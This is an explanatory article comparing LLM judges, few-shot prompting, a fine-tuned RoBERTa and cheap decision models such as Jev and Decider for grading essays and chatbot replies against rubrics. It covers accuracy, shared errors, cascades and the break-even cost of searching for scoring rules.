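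Using several judges on the same text also does little to improve accuracy. Rao and Callison-Burch replaced one judge with three or five runs of the same model and combined the verdicts, using CHARM-100, a set of 100 artificial chatbot conversations with six criteria. Accuracy rose by at most 1.1 points for Gemini 3 Flash, fell by 2.0 to 4.1 points for GPT-5.4-nano, and rose by 2.1 to 5.4 points for Llama 3.1 8B, which still agreed with the labels no better than chance. A panel of all three models was less accurate than Gemini alone (57.1% compared with 60.4%). They ran each version only once, so some of these differences may be random. In RubricBench, sampling more drafts of the rubrics didn't improve them either.

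Adding a few graded examples to the prompt was a better use of money. On RiceChem, a set of student answers to four university chemistry questions, five examples per criterion raised Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy from 78.0% to 80.7%. In a separate series of runs, 20 examples raised accuracy from 77.2% to 80.8% and the cost of 819 verdicts from $0.51 to $1.07.

RoBERTa, a much smaller and older model, did better still on RiceChem, with 86.8% accuracy after fine-tuning on graded answers to the same four questions. But when it was trained on three of the questions and tested on the fourth, its accuracy was only 61% to 69%. A small trained classifier is therefore a good choice for a school only if it sets the same questions every year.

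### Decision models

Decision models are an attempt to make such classifiers work with any rubric. Like an LLM judge, a decision model reads a text and a list of criteria, but it returns only a probability for each permitted answer, without any written reasoning. Judging is very cheap because the provider charges only for input and one request covers the whole rubric.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* tests two decision models, TypeSafe's Jev and Perplexity's Decider, which has 27 billion parameters and public weights. The table shows their accuracy on four of the datasets, in percent, and the total cost of all 5,003 verdicts. The LLM judges made a separate call for each criterion.

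| Dataset | Jev | Decider | Luna | DeepSeek | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RiceChem (chemistry answers) | 81.0 | 80.3 | 77.8 | 79.2 | 76.1 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 77.1 | 75.4 | 70.4 | 76.4 | 79.6 |
| ELLIPSE (learner essays) | 13.4 | 47.1 | 14.1 | 15.0 | 29.8 |
| HelpSteer2 (chatbot replies) | 48.6 | 63.1 | 39.2 | 46.8 | 54.6 |
| **Total cost, all datasets** | $0.06 | $0.06 | $1.84 | $4.18 | $20.59 |

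The LLM judges cost about 30 to 360 times as much as the decision models. They also took between 14 minutes and an hour and three-quarters, while Jev finished in 29 seconds and the Decider in about two and a half minutes.

The LLM judges cost more but were seldom significantly more accurate. The researchers compared each decision model with three LLM judges on nine sets of texts, for 27 comparisons per model. Jev was significantly better in four and significantly worse in four. The Decider was significantly better in eight and significantly worse in five. Many of the remaining comparisons had too few texts to show which judge was better.

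The essay results are poor for most judges. Human raters placed 36% of the ELLIPSE scores in the top two levels, while Jev and the three LLM judges placed at most 4% there. Other researchers found the same harsh grading on the ASAP essays. The Decider largely avoided this harshness and came close to the 51% rate at which two human raters gave the same score. Its lead on HelpSteer2 means less, because its training data included human scores from that dataset. HelpSteer2 is also a weak test of judging, since a program that gave every reply the same score on each criterion would have been right 60% of the time.

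A cheap judge would be most useful if an LLM judge could catch its mistakes. But on the 84 errors about which Jev was most confident, the three LLM judges repeated Jev's wrong answer in 96% of their verdicts. If their errors had been unrelated to Jev's, the figure would have been about 50%. For the Decider, the figure was 86.5%, compared with an expected 48%.

Some of these shared errors may come from the labels. Most of Jev's confident errors were on texts where the human raters disagreed, so a judge could give a defensible answer and still count as wrong. All the judges also read the same criteria, which may have left out conventions the raters knew.

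Because the errors overlap, combining the two kinds of judge saves money without adding much accuracy. The researchers simulated a *cascade*, in which a decision model judges everything and passes only the cases it is least certain about to an LLM judge. With Jev as the decision model, the cascade roughly matched the best LLM judge for less than half the cost on seven of the nine sets of texts. But it never beat the best single judge by more than 1.5 points when the researchers set the cut-off for certainty on one half of the texts and tested it on the other.

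Decision models could also make the search for scoring rules cheaper. At Jev's prices, 6,000 essay scores would cost about nine cents. But the search would find rules that suit Jev, which might not suit an LLM judge. A decision model also gives no reasons, so it is a poor choice for a teacher who has to explain a mark.

### When a search pays for itself

A one-off search can save money if it makes a cheap judge as accurate as a more expensive one. Let F be the cost of finding the rule, c the cheap judge's cost per text and d the expensive judge's cost per text. The search has paid for itself after

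n = F / (d − c)

texts.

Suppose a school is choosing between GPT-5.6 Luna with a learned rule and Gemini 3.8 Flash with an ordinary rubric. On the learner essays, with six criteria in a single call, Luna cost 0.14 cents per essay and Gemini cost 2.10 cents, so Luna saves 1.96 cents per essay. The table shows how many essays the school would have to grade for these savings to cover different one-off costs. It assumes that Luna runs the search and, as before, that grading 200 essays costs $500.

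| What the school pays for | One-off cost | Essays to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 6,000 scoring calls | $2.67 | about 140 |
| 100,000 scoring calls (500 rewrites, each scored anew) | $45 | about 2,300 |
| 6,000 scoring calls and 200 new human scores | $503 | about 25,700 |

A school that already has 200 graded essays would recover the cost of the search within a few classes. A school that has to pay for the grading may never reach the 25,700 essays needed to recover its costs, although a national examination could exceed that number in a single sitting.

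The calculation depends on the learned rule closing the accuracy gap, which nobody has tested for these judges. With the whole rubric in one call, Luna's scores matched human scores on about 20% of the learner-essay criteria, and Gemini's matched on about 36%. Luna's scores were about one level too low on average, so a more lenient rule might correct much of the difference, but the school would have to check this on essays not used in the search.

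A more expensive model also isn't always a better judge. In the same study, Gemini 3.1 Pro cost about three times as much as Gemini 3.8 Flash but was less accurate on the HelpSteer2 replies (49.1% compared with 54.3%). In that case, the school could save money by switching to the cheaper model, without searching for a rule.

If the search and both judges became ten times cheaper, the first break-even point would stay at about 140 essays, because the one-off cost and the saving per essay would fall by the same factor. But for a school that had to pay for new grades, the break-even point would rise from 25,700 essays to about 255,000, because human grading would cost as much as before.

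A lower price may also come with a newer model, and a rule fitted to one judge may not suit the model that replaces it. The school might have to repeat the search each time it changed models. It could reuse the 200 human scores, so each repeat would cost only the model calls.
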